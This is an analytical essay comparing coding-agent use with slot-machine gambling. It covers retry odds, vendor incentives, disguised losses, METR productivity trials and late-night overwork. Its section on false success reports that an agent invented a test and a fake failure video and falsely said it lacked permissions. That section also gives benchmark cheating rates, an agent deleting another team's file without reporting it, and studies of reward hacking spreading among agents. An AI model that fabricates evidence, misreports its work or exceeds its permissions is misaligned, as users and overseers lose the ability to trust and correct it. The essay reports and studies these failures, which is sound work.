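Noticing a real difference between coding agents takes more runs than anyone makes in ordinary work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and scored every result on flights the agents had never seen. Scores from identical runs of one combination typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. In a comparison of two combinations with three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

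When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, the success rates of many models fell. A user who rewords her prompt may therefore have caused the improvement she sees without learning anything she can use again. If "cancel my subscription" works and "end my plan" fails, no general skill would have let her predict this, so she has little control over the result even though her wording affects it.

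### Whether harder tasks keep success uncertain

The comparison with gambling might stop applying if agents keep improving. One of the Hacker News commenters thought it would still apply, since anyone who gives an agent more and more advanced tasks will "eventually cross the line". On this view, users give better agents harder tasks, so their success rate stays in a middle range where the outcome of each task is uncertain.

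Users do seem to ask more of coding agents as models improve. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used the code editor Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages per user rose 44%. The number of messages about simple work rose 22% and the number about complex work 68%, mostly in the last six weeks. Developers first used better models to do more of the same kind of work, then moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Cursor sells the tool and published this summary, but it had no obvious reason to invent the delay.

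The second half of the idea, that success stays uncertain, is still a conjecture. Cursor's summary gives no success rates. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% in seven months. Over the same period, success rates in sessions that produced code rose for both software workers and others. Users took on more valuable work and still succeeded more often, so harder tasks did not cancel out the improvement in the models. However, value is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the mix of users also changed. A proper test would follow the same people through several model releases and check whether their success rates rise after each one and then fall back.

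Average success rates could also hide the effect. A developer who gives an agent twenty routine fixes and one ambitious project will see a high success rate overall, but she may spend her whole evening on the project.

### What a try costs and returns

A coding agent usually gives feedback faster than a colleague but more slowly than a slot machine. In *EverydayBench*, Opus 5.5 took about seven minutes per task in Claude Code, with a standard deviation of more than five minutes. A user who waited for each result could make eight or nine tries an hour, while a player on the faster machine in the Nottingham experiment could make about 480. The user can shorten the gaps between results by running several agents at once. Research on speed of play conflicts, so we can't tell whether the slower pace makes people more or less likely to keep going.

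The price of each attempt varies widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another. Both amounts are small compared with the value of the user's time. If an hour of her work is worth $60, a seven-minute wait costs her $7, unless she does something useful meanwhile.

A game's average return matters more than how often the player wins. A slot machine that pays 15 cents on nine of every ten 20-cent spins still takes the player's money. Agents differ most clearly from casinos on average return, since casinos could not stay open if players came out ahead. LeadDev reports on a University of Chicago study, based on 24 organisations, in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests and did not have to revert a larger share. METR (2026) now thinks developers are probably faster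 with AI than in its early-2025 study, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

More code does not always mean more useful software, and a user can repeatedly get exactly what she asked for yet gain little from it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains on individual tasks shrink before release because people still have to do other parts of the work. Across four app marketplaces, it finds moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Armin Ronacher's pile of unused tools fits this pattern.

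### When to stop prompting

Even if an agent saves time overall, the next prompt may not be worth sending. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of a user's tasks, and on those tasks each prompt works with a chance of 0.5. On the other 20%, no prompt will ever work. She can't tell the two kinds apart, except by trying. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ failures the chance that her task is solvable is

$$P(\text{solvable} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5^n}{0.8 \times 0.5^n + 0.2} = \frac{4}{4+2^n}.$$

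The chance that the next prompt succeeds is half of that.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 6 | 1/17 | 1/34 |

When she should stop depends on how long the job would take by hand and how long each prompt takes. Suppose the job would take her 60 minutes by hand, and each prompt takes 5 minutes to write, wait for and check. Another prompt is worth sending as long as its chance of success is above 5/60, or 1/12, so she should try a fifth time after four failures and take over if that fails too. If checking is slow and each try takes 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 1/4, and she should take over after two or three failures. If she counts only the minute it takes to type the prompt, she will put the threshold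 at 1/60 and keep going until seven tries have failed.

A coding agent's chance of fixing a bug falls with each failed attempt, which doesn't happen under a variable-ratio or random-ratio schedule. Retrying is therefore sensible at first and later stops being so, but nothing on the screen marks the change, and the sixth prompt takes as little effort as the second. A user who feels due a fix after several failures is more wrong than a gambler who feels due a win after a losing streak, because the gambler's odds have at least not fallen.

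The example treats all prompts alike, which is too pessimistic for a user who learns from failures. If an error message shows that the agent never saw an important file, supplying the file changes the odds, and she can reasonably start counting again. But she could also mistake any rewording for a fresh start, so it helps to check whether the new prompt contains information that the last one lacked.

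However, the example may overstate how often plain reruns succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 failed on 36.5% of first tries, and that four more tries produced at least one success in only about a third of those cases, compared with 62.5% under the invented numbers above. Current models may do better or worse when they retry tasks they failed the first time.

Planning on several tries from the start can also be sensible. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three results reliably beat a single run, once they had rejected any that broke the task's rules. That check mattered because the 10 runs that broke the rules, out of 312, included the seven highest scores. All of this assumes that the user can recognise a failure, which is harder when the agent reports success even after failing.

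### What vendors gain from a failed prompt

Much of a coding agent's unpredictability comes from the technology, so its vendor doesn't have to choose the odds of success as a slot machine's manufacturer does. Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero, so that it should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues did this, and repeated runs still differed because of small rounding differences and the way servers process many requests together. Removing the deliberate randomness can also lower the success rate. One of their models solved 31% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20% at zero.

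Vendors could still profit from unpredictability that they did not design. Anthropic charges developers $8 per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes, whether or not the result works. If each try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a user who retries until she succeeds pays $c/p$ on average, so halving the success rate doubles her average bill. Under a flat subscription, a failed prompt costs the user no extra money until she reaches her limit, and the vendor pays for the computing. The vendor then gains from retries only if they push her to a more expensive plan.

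Some evidence suggests that agents use more tokens than they need. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, over which token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as a leaner harness, at comparable success rates. But about half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, against 22% for the leaner harness, so some of the money paid for checking the code. In the comparison between $0.08 and $1.86 a run, most of the gap came from how much of the input the server could reuse from earlier requests. Such waste makes each attempt more expensive, but it doesn't make success less predictable.

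Training is a second possible source of bad incentives. Thomas argues that slot machines and language models are both "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction", since developers tune models towards answers that people like. In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, a position paper without new data, Morgan and Ackerman make a similar argument about creative work with chatbots. They argue that investors' demand for daily use pushes companies to make chatbots constantly praise and encourage users, which rewards them and keeps them talking. This mechanism differs from the one in claim A, because praise that comes every time is continuous reinforcement and would keep people prompting even if the work were perfectly reliable. Developers can also train coding agents on more than approval, because a program can run the code and grade the result.

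Vendors, however, also have an interest in making their agents reliable. Companies buy agents to get work done, and a developer can switch to a competitor's agent in minutes. Vendors advertise success rates, and Anthropic cut Fable's prices by a fifth while its score on the freelance projects more than doubled from the previous version's 17.9%. A casino has no comparable reason to let its customers win more. Vendors do have an incentive to sell more usage, and one Hacker News commenter compared a temporary offer of extra Claude usage to a casino's free spins. But that incentive gives them a much weaker reason to make a prompt fail than to make the next one cheap and easy to send.

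## Partial successes that feel like full ones

To follow any rule for when to stop prompting, users must be able to tell failure from success. Slot machines make the two harder to tell apart because some losing spins come with the lights and sounds of a win and others seem to stop just short of one. Coding agents produce results that resemble both kinds of loss, and they sometimes report that they succeeded when they didn't.

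### Losses disguised as wins

A player can bet 20 cents and get 15 back because modern slot machines let her bet on many lines of symbols at once. If she bets one cent on each of 20 lines and a single line pays 15 cents, the machine animates the matching symbols and plays a jingle, even though she has lost 5 cents. It goes quiet only after a spin that pays nothing. Britain now bans online slots from using such effects for these "losses disguised as wins".

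Players mistake disguised losses for wins even though counters on the screen show the total bet and the payout. Novices tend to ignore these counters, according to *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013). In the study, 96 gamblers played 200 spins with sound and 200 without on a realistic simulator. Each set of 200 contained 144 full losses, 28 disguised losses and 28 real wins, so the machine presented 28% of spins as wins, but players came out ahead on only 14%. With sound, players were more excited, by both their own reports and physical measures, and significantly overestimated how often they had won. Most preferred playing with sound.

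Players also behave as if they had won when they get back less than they bet. People usually wait longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss, and they wait longer after bigger wins. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which players sometimes got 2 cents back on a 1-cent bet and sometimes 2 cents back on a 20-cent bet. They paused equally long after both, although they had gained a cent on the first bet and lost 18 cents on the second.

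Scarfe and her colleagues then tried to make disguised losses easier to recognize. In their first experiment, 73 students played 200 spins on each of two machines with the same mix of outcomes. One machine played cheerful sounds after real wins and disguised losses and was silent after full losses. The other played an unpleasant sound after every loss, disguised or not. On that second machine, the students' pauses after disguised losses were more like their pauses after ordinary losses. They also gave lower estimates of how often they had won, but only if they played that machine second. Another experiment, with the unpleasant sound after disguised losses only, had similar effects. In an earlier study, muting the disguised losses had made little difference, possibly because the animations still suggested a win.

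These experiments fixed the number of spins, so they show how players interpret an outcome but not whether it keeps them playing. Scarfe and colleagues cite one study that tested this by letting participants continue for as long as they liked after 100 compulsory spins. High-risk gamblers played longest if they had seen a moderate number of disguised losses, rather than few or many. The researchers suggest that a moderate number breaks up long losing streaks, while a large number lets players notice that the celebrations mean little.

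### Near misses

Two cherries and a lemon are a near miss on a slot machine that pays out for three cherries. Some machines produce near misses far more often than chance would, because their software makes a reel more likely to stop just next to a jackpot symbol.

*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies, 41 of which covered near misses. Of 11 studies that measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat from arousal, 10 found large responses to near misses. Nine studies reported effects on people's motivation to play or on how long they continued. Several also found that people disliked near misses, sometimes more than ordinary losses, so a player can dislike a near miss and still want to keep playing.

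Arousal and a stated wish to continue are weaker evidence than continued play. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch measured persistence itself. They exposed pigeons, and later people, to near misses or to losses that looked nothing like a win, then stopped all rewards and counted responses. Near misses did not make either species persist longer, but the researchers came to doubt that this kind of test can detect such an effect, so their result doesn't rule one out.

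Their criticism of earlier studies does more to weaken the evidence for the near-miss effect. In a well-known experiment by Côté and colleagues, people played longer without wins if near misses continued to appear. But the training phase had 12 near misses and 9 wins, and a near miss preceded every win. Players therefore had a 75% chance of winning after a near miss and good reason to continue, whereas on a real slot machine a near miss does not predict the next spin.

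In another often-cited study, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After wins and near misses stopped, the groups played about 6, 10 and 7 more times on average, respectively. The spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few very persistent people could have produced the difference. Later attempts to reproduce such results mostly failed, and data from 36 players at electronic roulette terminals in a casino showed no effect. Near misses clearly excite people, but the evidence that they prolong gambling is poor.

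### Software that works, at a loss

In coding, the closest equivalent of getting 15 cents back on a 20-cent bet is a success that takes more time than it saves. Suppose a developer could write a feature by hand in 60 minutes. With a coding agent, she gets a working feature after 80 minutes of prompting, waiting, checking and correcting. She has spent 80 minutes to save 60, the same ratio as in the slot-machine example.

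The developer is less able than the gambler to notice the loss. A slot machine displays both the stake and the payout, but nothing on her screen shows that the job would have taken an hour by hand. She has to estimate that time herself, and she will probably do so just after watching the new feature run for the first time.

An app can also appear to work while doing less than the user asked. In January 2026, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, described nine recurring patterns in the failures of five coding agents. The most serious and common problems concerned error handling and business logic (the rules the software should apply, such as who qualifies for a refund). The lab calls these failures dangerous because they are often silent. The code seems to run without errors, but the app doesn't do what the user asked.

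Such an app resembles a disguised loss because the feedback is better than the result. The like button that changes colour without saving the like is a small example. A slot player could discover her loss at once by reading the counter, but a user may have to test many cases to find a silent defect. How often users catch these defects depends on how they check, which we can't learn from experiments on disguised losses. In the gambling experiments, an unpleasant sound helped players recognise these losses better than silence did. The counterpart in coding is a failed test, which a silent defect doesn't produce.

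### Features that are almost done

Philipp Dubach reports in an essay on AI coding tools that 66% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. DAPLab mentions a common saying that vibe coding gets people about 70% of the way. The first draft looks great, but the application starts to break as the user adds features.

A near miss is a reason to continue only if it contains information. Pisklak and colleagues give the example of a novice practising free throws in basketball. When the ball hits the rim, she learns that her throw was better than one that missed by a metre, so she should throw the next one in much the same way. A slot machine player who gets two cherries and a lemon learns nothing that would help on the next spin.

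Coding is usually closer to basketball than to gambling. If nine of ten tests pass and the tenth gives a clear error message, the user learns from the result and the agent can use the message in its next attempt. Continuing after such a result is often reasonable, even if it looks like a gambler's persistence.

But a feature can also stay almost done for a long time, because a change that fixes one defect may introduce another. As an illustration, suppose that each prompt fixes one existing defect with probability $f$ and, independently, adds a new one with probability $b$. If one defect is left, the chance that the next prompt finishes the feature is $f(1-b)$. The average number of prompts needed to finish is

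$$\frac{1}{f-b},$$

as long as $f$ is greater than $b$. With $f = 0.6$, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a prompt adds a defect | Chance that the next prompt finishes the feature | Average number of prompts to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 42% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10 |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance that the next prompt works falls by less than half, but the expected work increases fivefold. A user with one defect left would see much the same thing in any of these cases. She can judge how close the feature is to completion, but she also needs to know how often the agent breaks something else, which she can learn only by keeping track over many prompts. If the agent adds defects at least as fast as it removes them, the average number of prompts needed to finish is infinite.

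A developer's near miss misleads her because it contains some information, unlike a gambler's near miss on a slot machine, which misleads because it contains none. By one measure she really is close to finishing, but she may misjudge how much work remains. That mistake could keep her prompting even if near misses were not rewarding in themselves.

### Agents that report success falsely

A coding agent can also report success when it has achieved nothing and invent evidence to support the report, whereas in gambling a loss disguised as a win at least returns part of the stake.

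In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), software engineer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find which commit (a saved change in a project's history) had introduced a bug. He gave it a range of dates, but Codex first named a commit from after that range, which was impossible. After one or two more obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible commit. Luu asked it to prove or disprove that this commit had introduced the bug, and it reported that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

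Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the project's normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked the necessary permissions and offered a video from a different browser setup. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu found it convincing, but something felt wrong, so he tried both versions by hand and found that the commit had not caused the bug. Codex had built an artificial environment that produced a fake failure.

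Each time the user asked for proof, the agent had produced more persuasive evidence for the same wrong answer. A user who had accepted the reported test or the video would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

The next commit that Codex named was the right one. Luu writes that the agent had still saved him a huge amount of time, and that he immediately wondered how he could get more of this. He then used agents more and more heavily. He had caught the false result, got the right one soon afterwards and judged the exercise worthwhile, so an ordinary decision to use a useful but untrustworthy tool explains his behavior at least as well as claim A does. His story is also poor support for claim B, since he did check, though unlike most users he has spent much of his career thinking about software testing.

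False success is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
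| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The measure includes both false reports and cases where an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The rates also depend on the chosen scenarios, so the 63% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash shouldn't be read as how often it cheats on everyday requests. But the models differ so much that how often a user encounters false success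 must depend heavily on which one she uses.

False reports also distort comparisons between agents. Two agents might each complete 60 of 100 tasks, but the first reports all 40 failures while the second reports only 10 and presents the other 30 as successes. A user who relies on the closing messages will think the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 90%. She will prefer the second, although a third of its reported successes are false.

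The dishonest agent's results also look more regular to this user. By the formula $p(1-p)$, the variance of the results she sees is 0.24 with the honest agent and 0.09 with the dishonest one. False success therefore fits poorly with a theory in which visible uncertainty keeps people prompting. It gives her a reason to check less, which falls under claim B and does not depend on intermittent rewards.

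The way people set up the work can encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of earlier submissions. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with the record still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If a goal-based loop, as described earlier, requires only that the tests pass, it may end with a cheat, and a rejected cheat that stays on record may serve as an example for the next agent.

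Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model put 217 under reward hacking, 87 under faked metrics and 45 under tampering with tests. Far more, 1,566, were about agents that did more than the user wanted. The complaints are unverified, and the shares are weak evidence of how common each problem is. People can only complain about a false success they have discovered, so the collection will undercount the best-disguised ones.

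### METR's 2025 trial

If users often mistake partial successes for full ones, we would expect them to overestimate how much coding agents help them overall. The best-known evidence that they do comes from METR's early-2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025).

The trial had 16 experienced developers, who worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task then had a random 50% chance of allowing AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7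 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working times and earned $150 an hour.

The researchers compared average completion times, adjusting for the expected difficulty of each task:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1.$$

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, this means they took about 119 minutes but thought they had taken about 80.

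METR's study design avoids a common weakness of productivity studies. Counting lines of code or pull requests can make AI look better than it is, because agents write longer code and developers may split their work into smaller pieces. METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI. The projects also had strict reviewers, so a completed task usually meant good code. The slower tasks are therefore fair examples of disguised losses, because the developer got working code but spent more time on it than it would have taken by hand.

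Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also thought later models might speed up developers even in the same setting.

### What METR found in 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

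METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who participated said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI probably helped most, so the true gain was likely larger than the estimate.

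Other problems made the estimate uncertain. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which also discouraged people from joining. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR therefore based its view that developers had become faster mainly on conversations with them.

A later METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, distinguishes between speed and value. For example, an agent might let someone build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but she gains little value if the dashboard hardly matters to her project.

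The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Respondents evidently did not treat all fast output as equally useful, which counts against the idea that people are simply impressed by the amount of code. But the estimates of both speed and value could still be too high. Researchers at METR examined the seven respondents who gave the highest estimates of value, at ten times or more. They could inspect the finished work of two, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

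METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them overcorrect. They may also do work that benefits less from AI. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Individuals may also overestimate the gain because some of the extra work falls on other people. *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (2026), a review, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request rose several times faster. The extra work could still be smaller than the gain, so the data don't prove a net loss. But a developer who counts only her own hours will miss the time a reviewer spends on her code.

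### Misjudged speed and the gambling comparison

The 2025 trial shows that people can lose time with AI while believing they have saved it. We would expect this if partial successes worked like disguised losses, but the trial is weak evidence that they do.

One reason is that the developers had most of the error before the trial began. If misleading successes during the work had caused it, their estimates should have risen during the trial, but they fell slightly, from 24% to 20%. The developers may have acquired the error from earlier successes with AI, since nearly all of them had used language models before. But METR also asked outside experts to predict the result, and they were further off. Economists expected AI to cut completion times by 39%, and machine-learning experts by 38%. These experts had not done any of the tasks, so they could not have been misled by a celebration at the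 end of a turn about how those tasks went. General optimism about AI would explain the errors of all three groups.

The developers' estimates after the trial also have more ordinary explanations. Work that takes less effort may feel shorter. People may forget the minutes they spent waiting, or compare the agent's typing speed with their own and leave out the time they spent correcting its work. None of these explanations requires intermittent success, because they could all apply to a tool that saved or wasted the same amount of time on every task.

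The size of the gap is also uncertain. In its May 2026 report, METR knew of only one study that had compared developers' beliefs with measured times for the same people and the same quantity, its own trial of 16 developers. Dubach argues that the gap replicates and is more robust than the slowdown, but surveys showing that developers distrust AI output don't replicate it, because they don't measure speed.

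Developers' refusal to work without AI is also weak evidence of compulsion. METR's survey found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access to AI tools for that month. A gambler who wants to keep playing might make a similar sacrifice, as might a developer who believes that AI doubles the value of her work. If she is right, it is sensible to refuse to spend 20 hours on a task that an agent can finish in two. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI.

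An experiment modelled on the one by Scarfe and colleagues could separate these explanations. Developers would do the same tasks with the same agent. At the end of each turn, some would see a cheerful message about completed work, and others would see a plain account of the minutes spent and the tests still failing. If the cheerful messages made people overestimate the time saved, partial successes would be working the same way as disguised losses. The researchers would also have to count the prompts developers sent after the agent stopped succeeding, and the planted errors they missed, to learn whether the overestimate affected how long they persisted or how well they checked the work.

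## Absorption, long sessions and difficulty stopping

If claim A is right, some people should find it hard to stop prompting, and many developers say they do. They describe losing track of time, missing sleep and giving up weekends. Slot-machine players describe similar experiences, and researchers have studied them for longer.

### Flow and dark flow

Csikszentmihalyi identified three conditions for flow: clear goals, immediate feedback, and a challenge that matches the person's skill. People in flow concentrate deeply, lose track of time, feel in control and enjoy the activity for its own sake. He also warned that some people could become addicted to seeking flow, so that "the self becomes captive of a certain kind of order" and avoids the messier parts of life.

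Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) studied absorption in gambling in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*. They recruited regular slot-machine players at a casino in Ontario and excluded 15 who had pressed the button rapidly to finish the experiment sooner. The remaining 136 included 39 problem gamblers and another 30 people at moderate risk.

Each person played 250 spins on each of two games in a real slot-machine cabinet. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money bet. One game spread each bet over 20 lines, and the other put it all on a single line.

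| Outcome | 20-line game | Single-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Full losses | 168 | 237 |
| Losses disguised as wins | 49 | 0 |
| Real wins | 33 | 13 |

The 20-line game gave celebratory feedback on about a third of all spins, compared with about 5% for the single-line game. Dixon and colleagues think losses disguised as wins make play feel smoother by breaking up losing streaks. After each game, players rated five statements, such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", and their average rating was their dark flow score.

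Players with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow. The correlation was 0.57 for the 20-line game and 0.49 for the single-line game, a small but statistically significant difference. Depression symptoms also correlated with dark flow in the 20-line game, at 0.51. Enjoyment was not clearly related to gambling problems. Dixon and colleagues suggest that some people gamble to escape a low mood, and that absorption relieves it by keeping them from dwelling on their troubles.

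These are correlations from a single session, and gambling losses can also make people depressed. Because everyone played the same number of spins, the experiment can't show whether absorbed players find it harder to stop. The five statements describe absorption of any kind, and a novelist might agree with all of them after a good day's writing. Flow is "dark" only if it does harm, and the scale doesn't measure harm. A developer who loses track of time while prompting may therefore just be enjoying the work.

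### Flow in vibe coding

In *Good Vibrations?*, Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025) analysed 46 Reddit discussions, 88 LinkedIn posts and 11 interviews about vibe coding. They had not planned to study flow, but people brought it up in all three sources. An interviewee with 46 years of programming experience said that vibe coding "brings back the joy of programming". Another found it "sort of intoxicating" to hand the agent so many decisions.

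Pimenova and colleagues argue that vibe coding supports the conditions for flow, while Thomas, who linked it to dark flow, argues that it does not. Both can be right, because they are considering different kinds of feedback. A user sees within minutes whether a new button appears on the screen, but she may not learn for weeks whether the code behind it is sound. The quick feedback may be enough to absorb her.

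In this study, trust helped people stay in flow, and reviewing code interrupted it. One commenter complained that working so fast and in "constant code review mode" left them mentally exhausted at the end of the day. Some people asked the AI to review its own code instead, which kept the session moving but relied on the AI to catch its own mistakes. Someone who wants to stay absorbed has a reason to check less, even if the agent's successes are predictable.

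Failures also interrupted flow. People complained about slow responses and agents that kept repeating the same wrong suggestion. This counts somewhat against claim A. A slot machine can disguise losses as wins, but an agent stuck on a visible bug mostly frustrates its user. If absorption keeps people prompting, they might continue for longer with a reliable agent than with an erratic one.

Many professionals work in a less absorbed way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, a 2025 study, found that experienced developers planned before building, supervised their agents and validated the output. They generally enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control. Neither this study nor the one by Pimenova and colleagues shows how long people keep prompting or whether they can stop.

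### Lost sleep and "one more prompt"

Some developers say they struggle to stop working with AI coding tools. In LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), the veteran developer Steve Yegge calls AI coding "genuinely addictive" and describes suddenly falling asleep after long sessions. Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, reports working later because "I can't get myself to get up from the computer". Another LeadDev article profiles Chuck, a security architect with 27 years' worth of ideas for better software. He often stays up into the early morning building them, and sometimes drives to a remote corner of the company car park to nap during the workday.

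These accounts are good evidence that the experience exists, but they can't show how common it is. The journalists were writing about people who struggle to stop, and people who stop easily have little reason to post about it.

The accounts also differ on the cause. Yegge compares each prompt to pulling a lever for random rewards, and Dhyey Mavani, an AI researcher at Amherst College, blames "constant, unpredictable micro-rewards". But Bhavin Sheth, who runs a software company, used to stop when he got stuck and now keeps going. He loses track of time most easily when things are working. Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, had always stayed up late when he was onto something new, but "now it feels like I'm onto something new every day". Steady success seems to be what keeps Sheth and Sims working, and they might have stopped if they had hit a bug the agent couldn't fix.

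The word "addicted" also needs careful interpretation. One commenter in Pimenova and colleagues' material wrote "I am literally addicted to it", but then described turning to AI whenever a piece of code got difficult and feeling like a fraud when people praised the results. That sounds more like unhappy dependence than an inability to stop at night.

The AI researcher Jiralerspong (2026), in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, calls himself a recovering "slopaholic". He describes a researcher who goes from one experiment a day to ten and proudly shows a friend a 15% improvement; something very similar happened to Jiralerspong. When the friend asks which dataset he used, the researcher doesn't know. The agent had invented the data, and only five of the 1,000 examples were distinct.

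His story combines long, exciting work with poor checking. He attributes the poor checking to the agent's successes, as it got enough things right that checking began to feel like a waste of time. Overreliance could plausibly develop this way without unpredictable rewards, so his story isn't clear evidence that such rewards lead to poor checking.

The company Coddy Tech surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly. Spektor (2026) reports that 43% kept coding after hours even when they had meant to stop, and 32% had put off sleep to continue. 商傳媒's *AI編程工具恐成癮* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, adds that 80% thought their use amounted to dependence and 51% thought overuse could lead to burnout. These figures are a poor guide to how common compulsion is. The 32% may include people who put off sleep once as well as those who do it every week, and programmers were staying up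 late long before they had agents. The survey would be more useful if Coddy Tech had also asked the same people about their late-night coding before they began using AI.

### Night and weekend work

Records of when people work avoid some of the problems of self-reports, such as faulty memory. Multitudes, a company that analyses software teams' work, studied more than 500 developers. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, their commits outside normal hours rose by 19.6% with AI, and they merged 27.2% more pull requests.

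The rise in night-time commits does not have to mean that developers worked longer at night. If their total commits rose as much as their pull requests, the share they made outside normal hours fell by about 6% ($1.196/1.272 \approx 0.94$). Demirer and colleagues found that interactive coding agents had much larger effects on output, raising commits by a cumulative 140%. Suppose a developer used to make 20 commits a week, two in the evening. After a 140% increase she would make 48, about five in the evening, without working longer. An agent can also commit code after its user has stopped working.

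A better measure is the number of days people work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and the researchers estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise in pull requests.

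This estimate counts days, so it would miss people working later into the evening on days they would have worked anyway. A few people like Chuck would also barely change the average.

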